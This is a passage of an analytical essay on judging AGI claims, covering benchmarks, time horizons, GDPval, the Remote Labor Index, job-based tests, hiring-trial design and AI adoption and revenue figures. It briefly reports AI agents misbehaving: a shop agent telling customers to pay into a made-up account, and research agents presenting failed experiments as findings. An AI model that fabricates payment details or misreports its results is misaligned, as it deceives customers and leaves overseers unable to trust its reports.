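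This assumption is doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without it. He found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so a small change in measured success could shift it by many minutes.

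*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, because a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. If so, a chart of rising scores is poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, even if every score on it is correct.

The longest horizons are also the least certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the collection has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. The model had also come close to solving every task in the collection, and testers need plenty of tasks that a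 model fails in order to locate the point where it fails half the time.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

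The usual tests leave out work that a computer cannot check, such as judging whether a research idea is worth a year of someone's time, so they miss a model's failures there. Developers also find it easier to train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program that runs. Benchmarks and training therefore favour the same kind of task, and the scores that rise fastest are the weakest evidence of how well a model can do the rest of a job.

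Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this selection makes METR's horizons far longer than anything AI achieves in real research. He relies largely on OpenAI's internal measurements. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These figures imply a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, whereas months earlier METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The models, tasks and scoring all differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Naam's explanation is plausible. The same figures also show rapid progress on real work, since the two completion rates were only 23% and 13% in March.

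### Tests that Astra has not taken

Any one benchmark samples so little that it makes sense to look at a system's results on many. The AGI Society's comparison includes OpenAI's own figures for Astra, which vary widely: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work with typed commands. The near-perfect scores that dominated the news were not typical. But percentages on different tests don't share a scale, so these figures don't prove that Astra is better at mathematics than at using a computer.

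The society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must converse like a person, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design.

The survey also includes the coffee test attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A language model can't attempt this without a robot. That counts against Astra only if the definition of AGI includes physical tasks, and Morris and colleagues require only non-physical ones. Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for, is harder to dismiss. Benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are closer to this test than puzzle games are, because they take their tasks from paid work.

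Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up earlier. They would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Fixing the list in advance prevents either side from changing the standard after seeing the results.

Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the society concluded that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. The research firm Forrester instead called Astra an early form of "competent" AGI, citing its learning, collaboration and tool-building. Forrester's analysts conceded that the learning lasts only for one session and that collaboration remains unreliable. Their category also allows for close supervision, so the disagreement is partly about how much AGI should require.

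Diario TI adds that leaving an ability untested doesn't show that the system lacks it. This is a fair warning to Astra's critics, but it doesn't support the claim that AGI has arrived. That claim covers the whole range of intellectual work, so it requires evidence from the untested parts too.

### What follows from a high score or a low one

A high benchmark score proves that a system is AGI only if nothing short of AGI could achieve it, and a low score rules AGI out only if every AGI would do well. *A bad definition of AGI* raises this second problem with the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory after they disabled external tools. An AGI that relied on such tools would also fail, so the zero can't show that GPT-5 isn't AGI.

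No benchmark described here comes close to meeting the first condition. If Faisal's report is right, contest software can do well on ARC-AGI-3, and a model can pass leaked programming problems by remembering the answers. A high score on sound tasks that were new to the model shows that the set-up tested can do work of that kind, and it will probably manage similar tasks under similar conditions. A high score may also refute a claim that AI cannot do something. It doesn't show that the system will manage different work, keep working for months or fail rarely enough to run unsupervised.

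A low score can result from a poor harness or flawed tasks, and these are the first explanations to check. Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, so the original 13.3% was far below the limit of its ability. But if a system has the best available tools and still fails sound tasks that most people can do, that is strong evidence that it is not AGI.

Astra's score of 62.7% is hard to interpret. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra falls short of that. But OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored lower, at 48%, even though the testers could remember their own plans. Astra's score shows that it depends on having its memory managed for it. This dependence is a reason to deny that Astra is AGI only if one thinks the model must have the ability on its own.

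An AI system could get top marks on every existing benchmark and still lack abilities that those benchmarks don't test. Todd expects that some of the abilities AI lacks will be hard to turn into a benchmark. One weakness he listed in the models of early 2026 was managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Nobody can score that with an answer key, because the outcome depends on whether the contractor turns up and whether the customer likes the colour.

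## Testing systems on whole jobs

In a whole-job test, an AI system must deliver work that an employer or client would pay for, rather than answer isolated questions. *Beyond the Turing Test* frames this as whether an AI can "hold down a job". The test relies on the kind of judgment a homeowner can make about whether she would pay for a newly decorated bathroom.

### Nilsson's employment test and its successors

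Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for Turing's imitation game. The test would measure progress towards human-level AI by the share of people's paid jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson's lecture slides give examples of these jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, ranks the employment test as more demanding than a test in which a robot must attend university and earn a degree.

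Three later proposals narrow the idea to a test that someone could run. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a test of whether an AI can make money in 2023. The computer scientist Andrew Ng described a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* at the start of 2026. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested an "Economic Turing Test", which the explainer *Economic Turing Test* summarises.

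| Proposal | Task | Judge | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | The jobs people do for pay, including physical ones | Not specified | Acceptable work; the share of jobs measures progress |
| Suleyman | Turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months | The market | $1 million |
| Ng | Several days of remote work, with training and feedback, on a job kept secret beforehand | The person who designs the job | Work as good as a skilled person's |
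| Mann | A contract of one or three months in a particular role | The client, who learns only at the end that the worker was a machine | A pass in half of all jobs, weighted by pay |

A high score on Nilsson's measure would not be enough to show that AGI exists, because a thousand separate programs, each built for one job, would score as well as one general system that could do a thousand jobs.

Suleyman's test is the hardest to cheat, because customers decide the result by spending their own money. He would let a person approve decisions, open the bank account and sign contracts, while the AI designed the product, dealt with manufacturers and ran the marketing. But profit also depends on luck and competition. If ten thousand copies of a capable system entered the same market, most would fail to make a million dollars, though each would be no less capable. The test also covers only one line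 of work, a weakness it shares with Huang's remark in March about an AI running a $1 billion company.

Ng keeps the job secret because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions. His example is a call centre, where the AI would receive training, take calls and get feedback. He rejects the original Turing test partly because imitating human typing errors helped to fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran the test. He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, but he does not specify how many jobs a system must pass. A few days is also too short to test monthly duties, such as closing a company's accounts.

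Of the four proposals, only Mann's sets both a long trial and a threshold for breadth. He would draw up a basket of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to compare prices between countries. He calls AI that passes his test transformative AI, not AGI, and his threshold closely resembles Karnofsky's jobs test. Weighting jobs by pay favours highly paid office work. Suppose an economy consists of a programmer earning $150,000 and four cleaners earning $30,000 each. An AI that can do only the programmer's job can do 56% of jobs weighted by pay, but only 20% if each job counts equally. Critics also call the 50% threshold arbitrary. Mann replies that the exact threshold matters less than whether AI is changing the economy. That is a reasonable answer from a forecaster, but it does not help anyone who has to decide whether a particular system has passed.

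### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more occupations than most tests of this kind, though it tests single pieces of work. It includes 44 mostly digital occupations with high total pay, drawn from nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and the average task takes an expert seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a customer from a price spreadsheet.

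For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a person. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work won or tied. In the first round, in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, ahead of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

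A system that matched the professionals would score 57%, not 100%, if graders called 14% of comparisons ties, because it would win half of the rest. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had 60% wins and 14% ties by February 2026. Graders therefore already preferred its work to the professionals' more often than not. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is the share of comparisons it won or tied, not the share of anyone's job it can do. The score doesn't measure how bad its work was in the comparisons it lost, and two human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

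OpenAI's launch page for Astra lists no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own adaptation of the test and placed Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. Under the usual formula for Elo, a rating system used in chess, a 45-point gap means Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. Astra also took fewer turns, or rounds of work: 24 per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for two of Anthropic's models. It may have stopped too early, and a different instruction might change that. Astra did better than Sol on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier. OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra and 18.1% for Sol, while Artificial Analysis, using its own version of the test, reports 69% and 60%, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on who runs the test.

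### The Remote Labor Index

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which supplies data for AI, built the Remote Labor Index from work that freelancers had already done. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes how they collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and kept 240 after checking them for completeness and quality. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of about 29 hours, and the median price was $200. One client wanted a new stone in the 3D model of an engagement ring, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

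Three evaluators see the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the AI's work for each project. They decide by majority vote whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (38 of 240 projects), 8.3% for Opus 4.8 (20) and 6.3% for GPT-5.5 (15). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate could lie anywhere between about 11% and 21%. Opus 4.8 passed only five more projects than GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' leaderboard has no entry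 for Astra.

The Center for AI Safety gave the agents generous conditions, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Some results still looked better than they were. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it.

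A judge who looks only at a picture of a design might accept flawed work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human evaluators did. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automated judge can help show which system is better, but it can't establish that a client would pay for the work. Opening a design in the right program and inspecting it takes skill, and AI judges are weak at the same parts of that task as the AI systems they grade.

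### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on one test of paid work and 6.3% on another. The scoring rules explain little of this gap, because in both tests people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's.

Most of the difference probably comes from the type of work. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval tasks as mainly research and writing that produce text, spreadsheets or slides, which current models handle well. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results evaluators can see or hear, so it has many videos, 3D models and designs. The agents also had to use less capable substitutes for some of the usual tools, because Photoshop and Fusion 360, an engineering design program, don't run on the Linux computers in the test.

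Length does not seem to explain the difference in results, even though an average freelance project takes a person four times as long as an average GDPval task. The Center for AI Safety found that success on its projects does not fall as the human working time rises, contrary to the assumption behind METR's time horizon. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

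The overall score then depends on the choice of tasks. If four fifths of a firm's work resembled GDPval and one fifth resembled the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5's combined score would be about 69%, compared with 22% if the proportions were reversed. Neither test is presented as representative of all paid work. Scale Labs drew the Remote Labor Index from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and GDPval leaves out occupations that are mainly physical.

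APEX-Agents, a third test in Brand and Burnham's review, has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours. The files an agent needs are mixed in with papers from unrelated clients. The best score in February was 30%, but the unrelated papers may explain only part of this low score, because the test's makers had also revised the tasks to make them hard for models. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers for more than 60,000 evaluations of AI on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI improved continuously across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks. They deliberately sampled work that a language model can at least attempt, so their results can't show how soon AI will be able to produce an animation for a client.

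GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also both give the system a complete brief and collect one delivery. They therefore don't test whether it can find out what a client wants, which is a large part of many jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues left tasks out of GDPval if they depended on unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or conversations with other people, and they found that models did worse when the instructions left out context. Scale Labs left projects out of the Remote Labor Index if they needed direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would mean that people delegate and check more of their work, not that AI could replace them.

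### Agents that run a shop or a research project

Longer trials include some of what these tests leave out. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers by text message, while Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts when customers talked it into them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent for such a business, a judgement similar to the one required by Mann's test.

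In a second phase, described by Anthropic in December 2025, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly stopped losing money, although staff could still talk the agent into foolish deals. These trials predate Astra by many months and did not include a human shopkeeper for comparison. The customers worked for the company that made the model, and some enjoyed trying to trick it, so the shop's profits are weak evidence of how the agent would perform in an ordinary one.

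Research projects make a harder test, because the worker has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. It could search the web, but nobody had published the answers. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

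They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the harness. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

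The agents failed at judgment. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five. In both projects, the agents tried reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up when the first results were disappointing, and presented the failures as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so the conference could have rejected them unread.

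Two papers are a small sample. The judges knew an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who have argued that AI will spread slowly, co-wrote the study. They and their colleagues published the reviews, and where possible the agents' papers and logs, so that others can check the verdict. They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw much the same failures. Nobody has reported such a trial for Astra. A test that scored each piece of engineering separately would have given Opus 4.8 high marks for a project that the client rejected.

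### Why task scores overstate job performance

A system that does well on single tasks can still fail at whole jobs, partly because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. If the system gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. To have a 95% chance of finishing the whole job, the system would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

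The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. In real work, mistakes often cluster. A system that has misunderstood the client, for example, may get most of the steps wrong. In the extreme case, a system gets every step right in 95% of jobs and every step wrong in the other 5%. Its success rate is then 95% for whole jobs as well as for single steps. The 36% figure therefore illustrates how errors can build up, but it isn't a forecast for a particular system.

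Checking weakens the result further. If the system or someone else finds and fixes four out of five mistakes before they do harm, the failure rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and the chance of finishing rises from 36% to 82%. People rely on checking too. An accountant who initially gets one entry in twenty wrong can still produce correct accounts, because the totals won't balance until she corrects her mistakes.

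Much then depends on how good the checks are. A programmer can run the code, and an accountant can compare two totals, but the AI judge in the Remote Labor Index passed work that a client would have sent back. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the checks found real faults, but the agent failed to repair them. A wrong choice early in a job, such as testing an idea on too little data, can also make the result worthless even if every later step is correct. Multiplying the success rates of separate tasks can't reveal that kind of failure.

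### How to run a fair hiring trial

A trial that could support a claim about most intellectual work would start by drawing jobs at random from official employment statistics, limited to those that people can do at a computer. If the developer picked the jobs, it would naturally pick the ones its system did well. The organisers should decide before the draw whether to weight jobs by pay or by the number of people who do them, because the choice can change the result. The sample would also need to be fairly large. If a system succeeded in 60 out of 100 jobs, the margin of error would be almost ten percentage points either way, so its true share might be barely half.

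Each trial should last long enough to cover the job's usual cycle more than once. Three months, the longer of Mann's two periods, would include three month-ends for an accountant and several repeat requests from the same clients. A shorter trial might miss mistakes that become apparent only when someone uses the work.

The AI should get the same documents, accounts, access to colleagues and amount of a manager's time as a new employee. With less, it would fail because it lacked information that any newcomer receives. A specially written brief containing everything relevant would make the test too easy, because finding that information is part of the job. People newly hired for the same positions should go through the trial alongside the AI, because some human hires also disappoint. The AI should be judged on whether clients accept its work about as often as they accept the new hires' work.

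Clients should judge the work without knowing who did it, but removing the name isn't enough to ensure this. Patwardhan and colleagues suspect that some of their graders could recognise models by their style, such as the frequent dashes in OpenAI's output, and Grok's output sometimes included its own name. If a job involves frequent video calls, it might be impossible to hide that a machine is doing it. Clients would also have to agree in advance that a machine might handle their work, and the organisers would have to protect them from serious mistakes. Clients should show that they accept the work by paying for it or renewing a contract, because they can easily be polite about work they don't have to buy.

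The accounts should include failed attempts, the time people spend on checking and the cost of repairing mistakes, as well as the developer's fees. Trying an AI first and paying a person when it fails saves money only if the attempt and the check cost less than the person's price multiplied by the AI's success rate. The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost about $600. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, the attempt and the check would have to cost less than about $95, assuming that the model succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. The Center for AI Safety allowed it to spend up to $150 on each project. At a success rate of 85%, the limit for the attempt and the check would be about $510.

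Finally, somebody should log every time a person helps the system. Kirgis and colleagues reported three interventions: they repaired the bug in the harness, gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite papers that were hard to follow. A manager might well do the last two for a new employee, so such help needn't disqualify a system if the human hires can get it too. But if an engineer spends every evening correcting the AI's work, the trial has tested the AI and the engineer together.

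### Whether a human job is the right test for a machine

Employers have shaped jobs around people. A job has about forty hours of work a week because people get tired, and it combines tasks that one person can learn. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, objects in a text for the OECD that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Measuring whether an AI has human-level abilities may therefore reveal little about how useful it is. Restaurants buy dishwashing machines, for example, even though the machines would fail a trial as kitchen assistants because they can't clear the tables or wipe the counter.

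The objection holds against using a hiring trial to predict economic effects. A system that could do none of a firm's current jobs might still be very useful once the firm had redesigned them. A machine without general intelligence might also replace a job, as the dishwasher took over much of the washing-up.

This objection is weaker when the question is whether a system has the ability that the term AGI implies. People move into jobs that others designed, with untidy files and unwritten rules, and they adapt. If a system works only after engineers have rebuilt the process around it, the engineers have supplied some of that adaptability. A system that passed in most of a random sample of jobs would have shown that it can do a broad range of the work employers already pay for.

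Failures need more careful interpretation, because some job requirements have nothing to do with intellectual ability. If the AI fails as a receptionist because visitors expect someone to carry their bags, or as an accountant because the law requires a human signature, the cause is custom or law. The organisers can state such requirements before the start, let a person meet them in every trial, and record how long that takes. They could also run a second version that lets the employer rearrange the work within a fixed budget. A system that fails in the original job but succeeds in the rearranged one is useful but depends on the rearrangement, whose cost the organisers can measure.

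## Reading adoption and revenue figures

Nobody has yet run a hiring trial on that scale, but employers decide every day whether to use AI and how much to pay for it. Surveys, user counts and company accounts record some of those decisions. These figures cover far more workplaces than any trial could, though they give much less detail about what the AI did in each one.

### Surveys of firms

The US Census Bureau tracks AI use in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks the bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business is surveyed about once every twelve weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The results represent all employers outside farming (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026), so they exclude self-employed people who have no employees.

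A firm counts as a user if it used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. A bank whose software approves thousands of loans therefore counts the same as a plumber who had a chatbot reword one email. For a long time the bureau gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a firm could also answer yes because it used technology older than chatbots. On this measure, 17.3% of firms used AI in the first half of November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

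The U.S. Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025, so figures from before and after that date cannot be safely compared. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that the earlier question asked about AI "in producing goods or services" to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. According to TechInformed, the broader question almost doubled reported use between surveys. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% reported using AI in September 2025 under the old question, then about 30% by February 2026 and 40.7% by October under the new one.

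The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and adds that this was formerly called AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference so far.

The headline adoption figure gives every firm equal weight, whether it has three employees or 30,000. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and that these firms employed 32% of all workers. The 32% includes every employee of those firms, whether or not they use AI themselves. If only the marketing team at a company of 10,000 uses a chatbot, all 10,000 employees are counted.

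Other surveys give much higher figures than the Census figure of 23.3% for firms with one to four employees. A US Chamber of Commerce report found that 66% of small businesses use AI, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Goldman Sachs found 86% among 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Owners who have signed up for a business course are probably keener than average to try new tools, and a question without a two-week limit also counts occasional users.

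The Goldman Sachs survey is more useful as a measure of depth of use. Only 18% of the owners who used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) also reports that 18% used agents, while 73% either used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. A business could therefore answer yes in any of these surveys even if AI did very little of its work.

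Firms seem able to predict whether they will report using AI. A Federal Reserve note (2026) shows that about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau in early 2025 that they expected to be using AI six months later, and the rate in late June matched that forecast. Just over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% did by late June. Asking firms about their plans therefore gives some warning of a sudden rise in adoption, but doesn't show what the AI will do.

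### User counts and usage logs

OpenAI says its products reach more than one billion people a week and more than two million businesses, twice as many as a year earlier (Financial Express, *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*, 2026). In the count of people, someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as a programmer whose agents run all day. OpenAI's revenue of roughly $50 billion a year works out to about a dollar a week per person, including everything businesses pay.

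Logs give a closer view of what people do with a model than a manager's memory of what the staff used. For its Economic Index, Anthropic uses an automated system to sort samples of Claude conversations by the occupational tasks they resemble. It also separates conversations in which people hand a task to Claude from those in which they work through it with Claude.

A chat log doesn't show whether anyone used the answer or whether it was any good. A question about contract law may come from a lawyer, a student or a tenant, but it is part of a lawyer's job only in the first case. The Anthropic Economic Index also covers only Claude, so its results partly reflect which customers Anthropic attracts.

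Shares of conversations are also easy to misread. If total conversations double from 100 to 200 while programming's share falls from 30% to 20%, programming conversations still rise from 30 to 40, an increase of a third. Neither percentage measures how much of the world's programming AI does, because the log doesn't include programming that people did without it.

### Run rates and booked revenue

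Paying for a product is stronger evidence that someone values it than trying it. AI companies usually announce their sales as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based revenue by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees. A customer who pays by usage and spent $100 in those 28 days adds $1,300 to the run rate, even if they leave the next day.

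*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that this formula gave about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, citing Anthropic's filing for its public share offering. Anthropic states in the filing that nobody has independently verified the figure, that it is not a forecast and that holidays can affect it. The table adds earlier values, including some from company statements that Willison (2026) collected in a May post.

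| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Company announcement |
| Early April 2026 | Over $30 billion | Company announcement |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | Company announcement |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | Press reports |
| End of September 2026 | About $71 billion | Ehsan's calculation from the filing |
| End of October 2026 | About $81 billion | The filing, unverified |

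Booked revenue, which follows accounting rules, was $16.956 billion in the third quarter. Four times that is about $68 billion a year, which is below the October run rate because the business was smaller in the third quarter. The gap can be much wider. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the full year was $4.6 billion. A comparison of one company's run rate with another's booked revenue could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

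Quarterly revenue and run rate also show a slowdown at different times. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose from $4.73 billion to about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. It rose a further 47% in the third, but the run rate suggests that much of that increase came early, because August and September together added only about $6 billion to the run rate. October alone added $10 billion, so someone who judged the trend in late September would have expected much slower growth than someone who judged it a month later.

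OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. In September, unnamed sources put its annualised revenue at almost $70 billion, up 70% since the start of the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) relayed a report that the true figure was about $50 billion, though this is still unaudited. Investors had reached the higher figure by adding 70% to an August estimate of $40 billion, a method that suited Anthropic's figures but not OpenAI's. If revenue grew by 70% to reach $50 billion, it started from about $29 billion.

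Some of the revenue does not come from ordinary work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. Revenue can also understate AI use, because the accounts of these two companies exclude the work people do with freely downloadable models and the AI that Google or Meta runs for its own staff.

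### How much work the revenue could represent

The newest run rates, $81 billion for Anthropic and about $50 billion for OpenAI, add up to $131 billion. OpenAI has probably grown since September, so $135 billion is a reasonable round figure. Comparing that figure directly with wages would understate how much work AI does, since customers buy AI largely because it costs less than a person.

If AI does work for a tenth of the human wage, each dollar of revenue represents ten dollars of labour at that wage, so $135 billion represents $1.35 trillion. In general, the value of the labour is the revenue divided by the ratio of the AI's price to the wage.

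The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has estimated that the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Global output last year was $118 trillion, according to World Bank data cited by Mint. About half of output goes to workers, and if a third of their pay is for knowledge work, knowledge workers earn about $20 trillion a year.

| AI's price as a share of the wage | Labour that $135 billion would stand for | Share of $20 trillion in pay |
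|---|---|---|
| One half | $270 billion | 1.4% |
| One tenth | $1.35 trillion | 6.8% |
| One hundredth | $13.5 trillion | 68% |

The bottom row would count as "most economically valuable work", but the middle row falls far short of it. Nobody knows the average ratio, so we can't tell from revenue alone whether AI does 1% of knowledge work or more than half. The bottom row can be ruled out because three quarters of American firms report no use of AI in the past fortnight, which would be strange if AI were doing two thirds of the world's knowledge work.

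The calculation also assumes that all the money buys finished work. On the Remote Labor Index, an agent could spend up to $150 on a project, a quarter of the $600 that freelancers charged on average. But Fable 5's work was acceptable only 15.8% of the time, so at $150 per attempt, each acceptable project would cost about $950. If all AI revenue came from work like this, most of it would pay for failed attempts, and $135 billion would correspond to only about $85 billion of freelance labour.

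Customers may also buy work they would never have paid a person to do, such as a summary of every email they receive. Valuing these summaries at a secretary's wage would add a large sum to the total, even though no secretary has lost any pay. Any time employees spend checking the AI's output also has to be subtracted. The result is closer to an upper limit on the labour AI has replaced than to an estimate of it. This limit is low for the small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey. If AI does the work for a tenth of the wage, $100 a month buys $1,000 of labour, or roughly a week's pay for one employee.

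When prices fall, revenue is a poor guide to growth in the work AI does. Suppose a supplier halves its price and its customers then buy 80% more work. Revenue drops by 10%, so an observer who still used the old price to estimate the work done would miss the increase. This matters in practice because OpenAI has cut the prices of some models to compete with cheaper ones.

Subsidies have the opposite effect. A customer may pay $20 for work that costs the supplier $40 to produce, but buy none of it at $40. Her purchase shows only that the work is worth at least $20 to her. Free users are an extreme case, since they count fully in user numbers but add revenue only through advertising.

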